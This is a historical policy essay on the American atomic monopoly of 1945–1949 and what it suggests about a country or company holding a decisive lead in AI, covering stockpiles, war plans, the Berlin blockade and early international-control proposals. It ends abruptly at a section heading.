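# The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a precedent for a decisive lead in AI

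## The four years of monopoly and why they are compared with a lead in AI

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945, when it carried out the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan. In those four years the American government offered to put atomic energy under an international body, on terms the Soviet Union refused. It also heard calls for a world government and for a war on the Soviet Union before that country had atomic bombs, but acted on neither. Meanwhile it kept making bombs. The monopoly ended sooner than most of its officials had expected.

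People who think about artificial intelligence have since also taken an interest in the episode. Some of them expect that one country or company will eventually have far stronger AI than anyone else, and they want to know what it should do with that lead. The United States was in a somewhat similar position with the bomb, and its officials left extensive records of their arguments about it.

### The bomb and its scarce ingredient

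An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron, one of the two kinds of particle in a nucleus, strikes a uranium nucleus and breaks it into two roughly equal pieces. The split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. With enough of the right material in one place, this chain reaction grows fast enough to cause an explosion.

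The physics was public before the war began. Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost at once. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it to himself. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts how Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet too after Hahn's discovery. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published anyway, reporting in *Nature* on 22 April 1939 that fission gives off enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions.

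No country had the material for a bomb. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a particular number of neutrons) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so a factory has to separate them by the slight difference in weight that comes from uranium-238's three extra neutrons (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history). Ord estimates that this separation took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. At its peak the project employed roughly one American in a thousand.

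A second route used plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium-238. Chemists can separate plutonium from the uranium, which made the material much cheaper, but a plutonium bomb needs a far more difficult design, in which explosives crush the metal inward. The United States followed both routes at once and finished its first bomb of each kind within three days of the other. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Enriched uranium (uranium with its share of uranium-235 raised) and plutonium are both called fissile material. This material was much scarcer than the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so American plans for control in the 1940s came to centre on mines, plants and reactors.

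### The main dates and people

Most of the dates below come from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the atomic negotiations written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute then at Oxford.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb (Trinity) |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan announces its surrender on 15 August |
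| 27 December 1945 | The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, announce their agreement on a UN commission for atomic energy |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) |
| 14 June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan, its proposal for international control |
| 19 June 1946 | The Soviet Union answers with a plan of its own |
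| December 1946 | Ten UNAEC members vote for the American proposal; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| 26 December 1946 | Soviet scientists achieve their first chain reaction in a reactor |
| June 1948 to May 1949 | The Soviet Union blocks the land and water routes into the western sectors of Berlin (the Berlin blockade) |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb |

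The serious diplomacy over control of atomic weapons took place in the first year and a half of the monopoly. The Berlin blockade, the sharpest confrontation of the period, came long after those talks had failed.

Harry Truman became president in April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died, and held office throughout the monopoly. James Byrnes, his secretary of state until January 1947, ran the early atomic diplomacy. Dean Acheson, who was Byrnes's under secretary and became secretary of state in 1949, chaired the committee behind the first detailed American plan. David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, led the committee's expert consultants. Most of the ideas in their report came from one of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in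 charge of the Manhattan Project, regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy almost from the day he took the job, and wanted a large American arsenal. Bernard Baruch, a financier, reworked the plan and presented it to the UNAEC.

Joseph Stalin made the decisions on the Soviet side. Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister for most of the period, negotiated with Byrnes, and Andrei Gromyko was Baruch's counterpart at the UNAEC.

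### Decisive and defensive leads

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. An actor has such an advantage when its lead, in technology and other respects, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). The result might be what *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy.

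That standard is very hard to meet. Mateusz points out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three wars as failures to impose what it wanted. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might have to be safe from both present and future attacks. So the United States' ability to destroy cities in August 1945 does not settle whether it had a decisive advantage.

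Many people who worry about AI think a small lead in it could become decisive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington policy institute IAPS, describes the usual mechanism, in which each improvement speeds up the next once a developer has automated its own AI research, so an initial gap of months could become very wide.

Definitions of a decisive advantage also differ on whether the actor must be willing to use it, which matters a good deal for the 1940s. Under Bostrom's definition, an actor can have a decisive advantage and decline to use it. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires both the ability and a plausible political readiness to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. By that definition, a government that could stop its rival only by killing millions, and would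 never do so, has no decisive advantage. Pimpale also notes that the advantage need not come from war. An enforceable treaty that put the most advanced AI work in one international project would give the advantage to the project's joint leadership. Some Americans had a similar arrangement in mind for atomic energy in 1946.

A defensive lead is one that its holder uses to protect itself and others from attack or catastrophe, not to conquer. A lead can be both decisive and defensive, because "decisive" describes its size and "defensive" describes how its holder uses it. When a country could dominate its rivals but promises only to defend, they have little evidence of its intentions besides the promise.

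A small example of such a lead came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it first to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), assumed that the head start would be short because similar capabilities would soon spread. It also argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Anthropic presumably meant something milder by "decisive" than Bostrom does, but a reader in Beijing might not interpret it that way.

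A country may have a stronger AI system than its rivals, but it can use that lead only if the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that works on defence policy, describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives.

### The choices open to a leader

Suppose one actor gets trustworthy advanced AI before anyone else. It could offer to share control of the technology, or use its lead to threaten its rivals or attack them while they are weak. It could also wait and see, or keep building and try to stay ahead.

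The United States had the same options after 1945, and each had supporters. It offered to share control through the Baruch Plan, though on debatable terms. Byrnes at first took a hard line in his talks with Molotov, with the bomb as unspoken leverage. Some senior officers argued for attacking first. The weapons programme continued without interruption during the negotiations. These options did not exclude one another, and the government never made a final choice among them. Zaidi and Dafoe describe its policy as closer to "muddling through" than to grand strategy.

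Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a magazine article on forecasts of the Soviet bomb, treats the question of how soon other countries would build a bomb as a crucial driver of American policy. A rival that expects to need twenty years to catch up has more reason to make large concessions for a share in control than one that expects to need four. The country in the lead is tempted to attack mainly when it thinks its lead is about to end.

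Current proposals for what to do with a lead in AI differ widely. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends giving the lead away. The world would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the best. The research organisation RAND prefers to put off the choice. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises RAND's advice to the US government as spending money now to preserve options, because nobody yet knows which course is best.

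### Why this case, and how much one case can teach

AI is often compared to nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that this analogy has prevailed over some fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and that it is leading policy astray. Her examples include a 2024 recommendation to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both examples are about reaching advanced AI first. The monopoly years bear on the later and less discussed question of what to do after getting there.

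There are few other historical cases of a state considering whether to give up its lead in a powerful technology. Zaidi and Dafoe call the episode a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and when influential people in the state with the monopoly "seriously considered giving up their monopoly". The next best case they can find is the effort between the world wars to put aviation under international control. By their own account, the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by the middle of 1946. But for some months before then, officials with real power worked on plans that would have ended with the United States handing over its bombs, and it is hard to name another leading state that got so far.

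The same four years can support opposite advice, depending on whether a writer focuses on the opportunity they offered or on what followed. Pimpale regards the early Cold War, when for a short time only one side could strike, as a close analogue to being first to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) also opens with the monopoly, but moves immediately to the arms race that followed and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

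The precedent is hard to generalize from, partly because only one country has ever held a nuclear monopoly. The making of the bomb allows some comparison because, as Ord observes, all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it, under different conditions and with different mistakes. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the course of events. One candidate is the death of Roosevelt, who had discussed the bomb's future with the physicist Niels Bohr. He died three months before Trinity and left the decisions to a vice-president who had known next to nothing about the project. The failure of international control in 1946 is therefore weak evidence that it must always fail, and the absence of an American attack is equally weak evidence that the next leader will hold back. Historians have also had much less source material on the Soviet side than on the American.

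Zaidi and Dafoe recommend looking less at the outcome and more at how the people involved took in information, formed beliefs and changed their minds. Ord similarly suggests treating the making of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map. Byrnes, for example, came to see in the autumn of 1945 that the bomb was not helping him in his dealings with the Soviets. By December he had adopted, with some changes, a plan by the government's chief science administrator, Vannevar Bush, under which the United States would give up its bombs in stages. Many chance events in 1946 might have saved that plan or ended it sooner, but Byrnes's discovery that the monopoly gave him so little leverage in negotiations depended less on chance.

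## What the arsenal could do, and what it obtained in the Berlin crisis

When Byrnes first tried to use the atomic monopoly as leverage, in September 1945, the United States had enough fissile material for perhaps one or two more bombs. Very few people knew how small the stock was, then or for several years afterwards. The bomb's influence on other governments therefore depended partly on what they believed the American arsenal could do. Its actual capability was quite limited until about 1949.

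### How many bombs there were

The US government kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary completed the official series for the early Cold War in 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). The official totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The other column comes from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals for many years.

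| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Both columns probably rest on the same data, despite the gap between them. NRDC's number for each year through 1959 is the average of the official totals for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. For example, 13 and 50 average 31.5, which rounds up to 32. NRDC labels its numbers as year-end counts, so it seems to have treated the official totals as mid-year counts (the government's fiscal year then ended on 30 June) and averaged them to estimate the stockpile at the end of each year. If that is right, the 13 bombs that Zaidi and Dafoe give for the end of 1947 are the count for the middle of that year, and the United States had about 50 when the Berlin blockade began in June 1948.

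Sources also differ because some count complete sets of parts and others count only the cores, the pieces of plutonium or enriched uranium at the centre of each weapon. The Department of Energy warns that it may revise its totals.

At the time, hardly anyone could have drawn up such a table. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law that put the bombs under civilian control, had just become chairman of Congress's joint committee on atomic energy in January 1949. In a speech that month, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, he said he did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948), a wire story printed in New Zealand, other members of Congress had told reporters that David Lilienthal assured them in secret testimony of "an adequate supply".

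### Parts, assembly teams and aircraft

Lilienthal was by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from the army in January 1947. When the commission reported to Truman on 3 April 1947, the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The armed forces had no teams to assemble them. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes someone in the room when Truman learned the state of the stockpile that year. The president "looked grim and gray, the lines of his face visibly deepened." Military planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

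For a time in 1946, technical problems also threatened to close part of the Hanford site in Washington State. Its reactors made the plutonium for the bombs' cores and the polonium for the initiators, small devices that release neutrons to start the chain reaction. Polonium loses half its radioactivity in less than five months, so without a fresh supply the existing bombs would have become useless fairly quickly.

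The bombs weighed more than four tons, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. The air force had 46 of these aircraft at the end of the war and 23 in working order at the end of 1946. By 1947, according to Battle, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had half its proper manpower and 22 B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb. The command had no access to the bombs, which the Atomic Energy Commission kept under guard. The president would have had to order the commission to hand them over before any attack.

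The air force had wanted far more than this from the start. On 15 September 1945, two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad sent Groves an estimate of how many atomic bombs the country needed. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog has reconstructed the arithmetic. Norstad's staff listed 15 Soviet cities of the highest priority and 66 of strategic importance, and allowed about three bombs for each, which came to 39 bombs for the short list and 204 for the long one. They added ten bombs to each total for enemy bases in the Western hemisphere and another ten to block movement through places such as the Suez Canal, making 59 and 224. Experience from the Second World War suggested that only 48 percent of the bombs would destroy their targets, because some bombers would be shot down or miss and some bombs would fail. Dividing by 0.48 gave a minimum of 123 bombs and an optimum of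 466.

Groves answered that the number was excessive, though he did not object to the purpose. He thought the staff had underrated the weapon, since Hiroshima had ceased to function as a city although the bomb had totally destroyed only part of it. On that reasoning, one successful bomb per city would usually be enough, and the Nuclear Secrecy Blog calculates that the totals would then fall to about 73 and 179. Even 73 bombs was more than the United States had at any time before the second half of 1948.

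Norstad's 48 percent figure allowed for losses after take-off, but not for unassembled bombs or aircraft that could not carry atomic bombs. An example with invented numbers shows how much these omissions could matter.

Suppose that a country has 60 bombs in storage, all in parts. Its assembly teams can get 30 of them ready in the time available. It has 25 modified bombers in working order, and each carries one bomb on the first strike, so 25 bombs take off. If 80 percent of the bombers reach their targets, 20 arrive. If 70 percent of those bombs explode close enough to the aiming point, there are 14 hits. And if a large industrial city takes two hits to put out of action, the 60 bombs have disabled seven cities. In general:

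*cities disabled = (the smallest of bombs in stock, bombs assembled and aircraft ready) × share that arrive × share that hit ÷ hits needed per city*

Doubling the stock from 60 bombs to 120 would not add any cities to the first strike, because the shortage is in aircraft. A foreign government that knew only the size of the stock would greatly overestimate what its owner could do in the first days of a war. The actual American shortages eased late in the monopoly. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the force in January 1949 had six assembly teams and more than 120 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs.

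### War plans that gave up Western Europe

American officers began planning for a war with the Soviet Union in March 1946. They always assumed that the Soviet Union would start it. Arguments for attacking first circulated at the same time but never became policy. The table summarizes the main plans, based on *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit, 1996), the official history of the country's senior military committee. For the plan called Pincher, it relies on *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), a study by an army historian.

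| Plan | Status | Main overseas bomber bases | Atomic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher, 1946–47 | A series of studies, never approved | Britain, Egypt, India | Transport, oil, tanks, ball bearings and other war industries |
| Broiler, early 1948 | Approved in outline for planning | Britain, Okinawa, and Egypt or Karachi | Urban industry |
| Halfmoon, May 1948 | Approved for planning | Britain, Egypt, Okinawa | To begin by day 15 of the war |
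| Trojan, January 1949 | Approved | Britain, Egypt, Okinawa | 133 bombs on 70 cities, beginning by day 9 |
| Offtackle, December 1949 | Approved after the monopoly had ended | Britain, Okinawa, later north-west Africa | 292 bombs in three months |

The planners needed these bases because most American bombers could not reach Soviet cities from home. The larger plans required holding Britain, and usually the area around Cairo and Suez, before doing much else. The planners intended to bomb Soviet industry, much as the Allies had bombed Germany's. Gentile argues that they did not regard atomic bombs as revolutionary and were planning to win a war, not to deter one. In a 1948 plan called Crankshaft, they considered mass attacks on the Soviet people, instead of on factories, to break their will, but decided that they did not understand well enough how killing civilians affected morale.

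None of these plans would have saved Western Europe. Under Halfmoon, American and other occupation troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine, resist as best they could on the way to French and Italian ports, and leave by sea. Bombers would meanwhile attack the Soviet Union from the edges of the continent. Under Offtackle, the Allies would probably have returned after about two years with some 41 American divisions, in an invasion like that of 1944. Broiler accepted the loss of the Middle East as well, at least for the first ten months.

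Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, objected in April 1948 that such a strategy would give the Soviet Union Western Europe's manpower and industry without a fight. He wanted a defence on the Rhine with European allies. General Carl Spaatz of the air force replied that the plan was only for an immediate emergency. That was partly fair, since the forces to hold the Rhine did not exist. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, asked whether it was wise to rely on the atomic bomb alone when nobody could be sure that the president would allow its use.

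Planners said they needed up to 466 bombs in 1945, about 400 in 1947, 133 in January 1949 and 292 by the end of that year. Norris contends that such requirements were arbitrary throughout the Cold War. The Trojan war plan gives his view some support, because its 133 bombs happened to be a number that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they could supply from the existing stock and two months of production.

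### The Harmon Report

James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, doubted that bombing alone could win a war. In October 1948, before committing billions of dollars to bombers, he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the air force could get the bombs to their targets and what would happen to the Soviet war effort if it did. The Joint Chiefs gave the second question to a committee of six officers from the army, navy and air force under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), reached the Joint Chiefs on 12 May 1949.

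The committee assumed that every bomb in Trojan's attack on 70 cities would reach its target. It had hoped to estimate the damage factory by factory, but American intelligence on most of the cities was too limited. It therefore used this method only for seven industries it knew something about. For the rest, it estimated the share of Soviet urban area the bombs would destroy, assuming that industry is mostly where people live.

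The damage would have been enormous but very uneven. Harmon's committee gave a 70 percent chance or better that the attack would knock out 76 percent of Soviet oil refining and all production of high-octane aviation fuel. The comparable figures were about 46 percent for raw steel, 59 percent for aircraft assembly and only 1.2 percent for electricity generation. Counting direct damage, casualties and general disruption, the committee estimated that Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 percent. It expected this loss to be temporary. Germany had raised its output of essential war materials under Allied bombing until 1944, and the committee thought the Soviet Union would recover in similar ways, though less efficiently.

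As many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the 70 cities would die, and another 4 million would be injured. The committee did not think that this would make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its hold on the country. It expected the bombing to confirm for most Soviet people what their government had told them about foreign powers, and to increase their will to fight. A minority might turn against the regime, but the Allies could gain much from this only if their armies and propagandists acted promptly, and under the war plans those armies would be leaving the continent.

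The attack also would not stop the Red Army from moving west. Soviet forces would use existing stocks for their first advances into Europe and the Middle East, and shortages of fuel and aircraft would begin to cripple them only later. The committee could not say when, because nobody knew how large the Soviet stockpiles were.

The target list also left out the Soviet atomic programme. The committee found that the United States knew too little about it to justify assigning it any bombs, and saw no evidence that the attack on the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of it by accident. So the United States could have killed millions of people in the spring of 1949 without preventing the Soviet bomb test that August.

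The officers still recommended using the bomb early in any war, because it was the only means of quickly doing serious damage to Soviet war production. They called the advantages of early use "transcending", but they were comparing it with fighting without atomic bombs. In either case, they expected the Allies to need armies, navies and a good deal of time to win. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's 1950 review of overall US strategy, similarly expressed doubt that even the complete destruction of the planned targets would make Moscow ask for terms or keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe.

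The committee only assumed that the United States could launch such an offensive, although Gentile presents this as the report's conclusion. The question of whether the bombs could be delivered had gone to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, who was confident that they could. He thought that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet and that the Soviet Union had few fighters able to operate at night or in bad weather. Denfeld replied that Vandenberg was basing his conclusions on assumptions because the facts were missing. Denfeld had an interest in the matter, since money spent on bombers would not go to the navy's aircraft carriers. But in March 1949 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served all the services, agreed with him that so little was known about Soviet air defences that the air force might well have underestimated them.

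Harmon and colleagues calculated that if only half of the bombs arrived, deaths would fall from 3 million (their rounded figure) to 1.5 million, and the share of Soviet urban area with at least medium damage would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent.

### Byrnes and the bomb in his pocket

The bomb could not win a war quickly, but it might still have been useful in negotiations, especially if the other side did not know its limits. Byrnes expected it to be. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary in early September 1945 that Byrnes was looking forward to having the bomb in his pocket at the coming meeting of foreign ministers in London.

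The meeting opened on 11 September, five weeks after Hiroshima. Byrnes wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which the Red Army occupied, before he would sign peace treaties with them. Molotov wanted a say in the occupation of Japan and a Soviet trusteeship over part of Libya. At a reception, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes, who came from South Carolina, answered that southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that if Molotov did not stop stalling he would pull out an atomic bomb and let him have it. Everyone laughed, but Molotov kept stalling. The conference broke up on 2 October without a joint statement. The formal reason was a dispute over whether France and China could take part in discussing the Balkan treaties.

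Molotov had evidently decided to act as though the bomb did not matter. When the ministers met again in Moscow that December, he had atomic energy moved from the top of the agenda to the bottom. Besides the agreement on a UN commission, Byrnes obtained a couple of extra ministers in each of the two Balkan governments, and promised American recognition in return. That was much less than he had demanded in London.

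The bomb did not help Byrnes in London in September 1945 because nobody there believed that the United States would destroy Moscow over the composition of the Romanian cabinet, a month after the two countries had finished fighting on the same side. The threat was also so obvious that if Molotov had made concessions, he would have shown that it worked on him and could have expected more demands of the same kind. Stalin took the same line in public a year later, while his government was spending heavily to build a bomb. He told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide the outcome of a war.

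### The Berlin blockade

The monopoly faced a harder test in Berlin. The four victors had divided Germany into zones and Berlin into sectors, and the American, British and French sectors were about 110 miles inside the Soviet zone. The Western powers had a written agreement for three air corridors to the city, but only a verbal understanding from 1945 for the roads and railways.

By early 1948 the Western governments had given up on running Germany jointly with the Soviet Union and were preparing to set up a West German state. The Soviet authorities responded by demanding, from 1 April, the right to inspect military trains to Berlin. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to tell his guards to open fire if Soviet soldiers tried to board. Washington told him the guards must not fire unless fired upon. He sent a train that did not stop for inspection, and Soviet officials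 switched it onto a siding, where it stood for a few days before going back.

On 18 June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany. The Soviet Union stopped passenger trains and road traffic the next day. On 21 June Clay tried another train, and this time Soviet officials removed a section of the track. They stopped all rail and barge traffic two days later, and cut off the electricity that the Soviet sector supplied to the western sectors. By 24 June the western half of Berlin, with more than two million people, could get supplies only by air.

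The American government had no plan for the blockade. Six months earlier the army staff had studied how to respond if the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of Berlin, and had concluded that nobody could supply the city's population by air alone. Clay ordered every available transport aircraft to Berlin anyway, and the first landed on 25 June. At the start they could carry about 225 tons a day. Clay doubted that this would be enough and proposed sending an armed convoy by road. He thought the Soviet side would probably let it pass, but admitted that it could not turn back once it had set off.

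Forrestal and other senior officials met in Washington on 27 June. They estimated that the food in Berlin would last about 30 days, or perhaps 60 if they sent dried food. They discussed withdrawing at a suitable moment, staying no matter what, even if it meant war, and holding on while they put off the decision, but could not agree. The next day Truman cut the discussion short by saying they were going to stay, "period". Later in the same meeting he called this a tentative position, which Condit reads as a second thought about staying no matter what.

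He also approved sending more B-29s to Europe, some to Germany and two groups to Britain. Clay had asked for them, arguing that the Russians were "definitely afraid of our air might". The two groups, with about sixty aircraft, began to arrive in Britain on 17 July. Butler's *History of Bombers in Europe* describes this as the first deployment of American strategic bombers to the continent. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and newspapers soon called the aircraft atomic bombers.

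In fact, the air force had not modified any of these bombers to carry atomic bombs. The only aircraft that could carry them belonged to a single group in New Mexico, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs in the United States. It is uncertain how much of this Moscow knew. Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, had access to some American atomic secrets until he left that autumn, so Stalin may have had a better idea of the stockpile than Senator McMahon did.

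On 30 June, Leahy and General Omar Bradley, the head of the army, had rejected a different bluff. The British had suggested that Clay look for places to station more troops in Germany, as part of a war of nerves. The two men refused because the Soviets knew that the United States had no more troops to send. The Soviets could be less sure that the bombers were a bluff, because the stockpile was secret.

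The administration also had to decide whether it would use atomic bombs if the crisis led to war. NSC-30, a National Security Council staff paper of 10 September 1948, recommended that the armed forces prepare to use atomic weapons, that the president alone decide when the time came, and that nobody seek a decision in advance for or against their use. The staff worried mainly about what others might hear. They argued that if Moscow learned Washington was even considering not using the bomb, this might provoke the aggression that American policy aimed to prevent. They also thought that Western Europe felt secure largely because the American bomb offset Soviet military power.

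This suited Truman, who could threaten without committing himself, but it was less welcome to the military, who were planning a war around a weapon they might not get permission to use. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, predicted that the American public would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided, and might force an unwilling president to use atomic weapons. Truman told Forrestal in September 1948 that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that he would if necessary.

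By the end of June British and American officers thought the airlift could deliver 2,000 tons a day. In the spring of 1949 it was delivering about 8,000, enough to supply the city with food and with coal for heat and power. In all, the aircraft made some 278,000 flights and carried about 2.3 million tons. The Western powers had also stopped trade with the Soviet zone, cutting off its coal and steel from the Ruhr. Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949, the date on the Harmon Report, without having stopped the new currency or the creation of a West German state.

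### Whether the monopoly restrained Stalin

The argument that American atomic bombs restrained Stalin starts from his decision not to seize the western sectors of Berlin. His army could have taken them quickly, but it closed the roads and railways instead and let the aircraft through. Cox points out in the Royal Air Force's journal that the Soviet Union could not have stopped the airlift without an act of war. When the airlift worked, Stalin gave up the blockade and accepted a public defeat. Weapons and Warfare presents this as choosing political defeat over the risk of a military one. A leader who faced no atomic bombs might have taken more risks.

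Stalin might have behaved the same way if the United States had had no atomic bombs. Cox notes that the Soviet side expected the airlift to fail, as the American army staff had, so for the first months it had no reason to shoot at anything. An attack on American aircraft would have meant war with the country that had out-produced every other in the Second World War, which had ended three years earlier and killed some 27 million Soviet citizens. That prospect would have been a strong deterrent even without the bomb. Stalin's caution over the air corridors fits both explanations, and no Soviet document establishes how much weight he gave to the bomb.

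The evidence that the bomb could force Soviet concessions is weaker. The bomb did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Berlin blockade, both of which came well into the monopoly. The blockade continued for ten months after the B-29s arrived in Britain in July. It ended after the airlift had supplied Berlin through the winter and the counter-embargo had hurt the Soviet zone, and these two developments explain the timing much better than the bombers do.

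The historian David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard study of the Soviet side, thinks that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but that it also made him less willing to compromise, because he was afraid of looking weak. That fits both Berlin and Molotov's behaviour in London. It also fits the economist Thomas Schelling's later distinction between threats meant to stop someone from acting and threats meant to make him act. If the bomb did deter an attack on Berlin, Stalin could comply by doing nothing, and nobody could prove that he had intended one. But to comply with Byrnes's demands, he would have had to back down in public.

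American leaders were cautious as well. The American and British chiefs of staff opposed Clay's convoy because their ground forces in Germany were too weak, and their plans called for evacuating the continent if fighting started there. The Red Army's ability to occupy Western Europe thus restrained the only country with atomic bombs, which is part of why Truman preferred supplying Berlin by air to sending the convoy.

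The bombers had a clearer effect on the allies. The British government accepted them at once, believing that their arrival, along with the airlift, would hearten the countries of Western Europe, France above all. *No Blank Cheque* (2007), a study of the arrangement in the *Journal of Military History*, describes how the bombers came without any agreement on operating terms. The two governments still had to work out what say Britain would have over an American atomic attack from British airfields. Meanwhile, American planners had gained a foothold in Britain, the one overseas base area that appeared in all of their main war plans.

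## The American offer of international control, from Acheson-Lilienthal to Baruch

In September 1945, while Norstad's staff were working out how many atomic bombs the United States needed, other officials were discussing how it might give them up. Niels Bohr had proposed international control in a memorandum to Roosevelt in July 1944, a year before Trinity. He warned that an arms race was coming and urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. He also wanted scientists everywhere to exchange information freely. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he gave no details of how control would work, such as who would verify it or what would become of the existing plants.

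Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, made a more limited proposal to Stimson in September 1944. They thought other countries could catch up within four years, so they saw little to gain from keeping the science secret. They recommended publishing it, withholding only manufacturing and military details, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections.

Stimson changed his mind several times about what to ask of the Soviet Union. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviets nothing without a real concession, such as a freer political system. By June 1945 he would have settled for an agreement on Eastern Europe or on international control, and in July he went back to demanding liberalisation first. In September, just before he retired, he proposed to the cabinet a bargain in which the Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and the United States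 and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retirement made this proposal easier, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk.

Bush's staged plan followed in November, and Byrnes took a version of it to Moscow in December. Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, had revised the plan so that a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Several members of Congress feared that Byrnes would give away information before any safeguards existed, and got Truman to promise that this would not happen.

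*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, describes the trade behind the Moscow agreement. Molotov accepted the American demand that the new UN commission proceed "by separate stages", mainly because Byrnes accepted that it would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within six months, each government was attacking the term it had conceded.

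### Why the consultants rejected inspection

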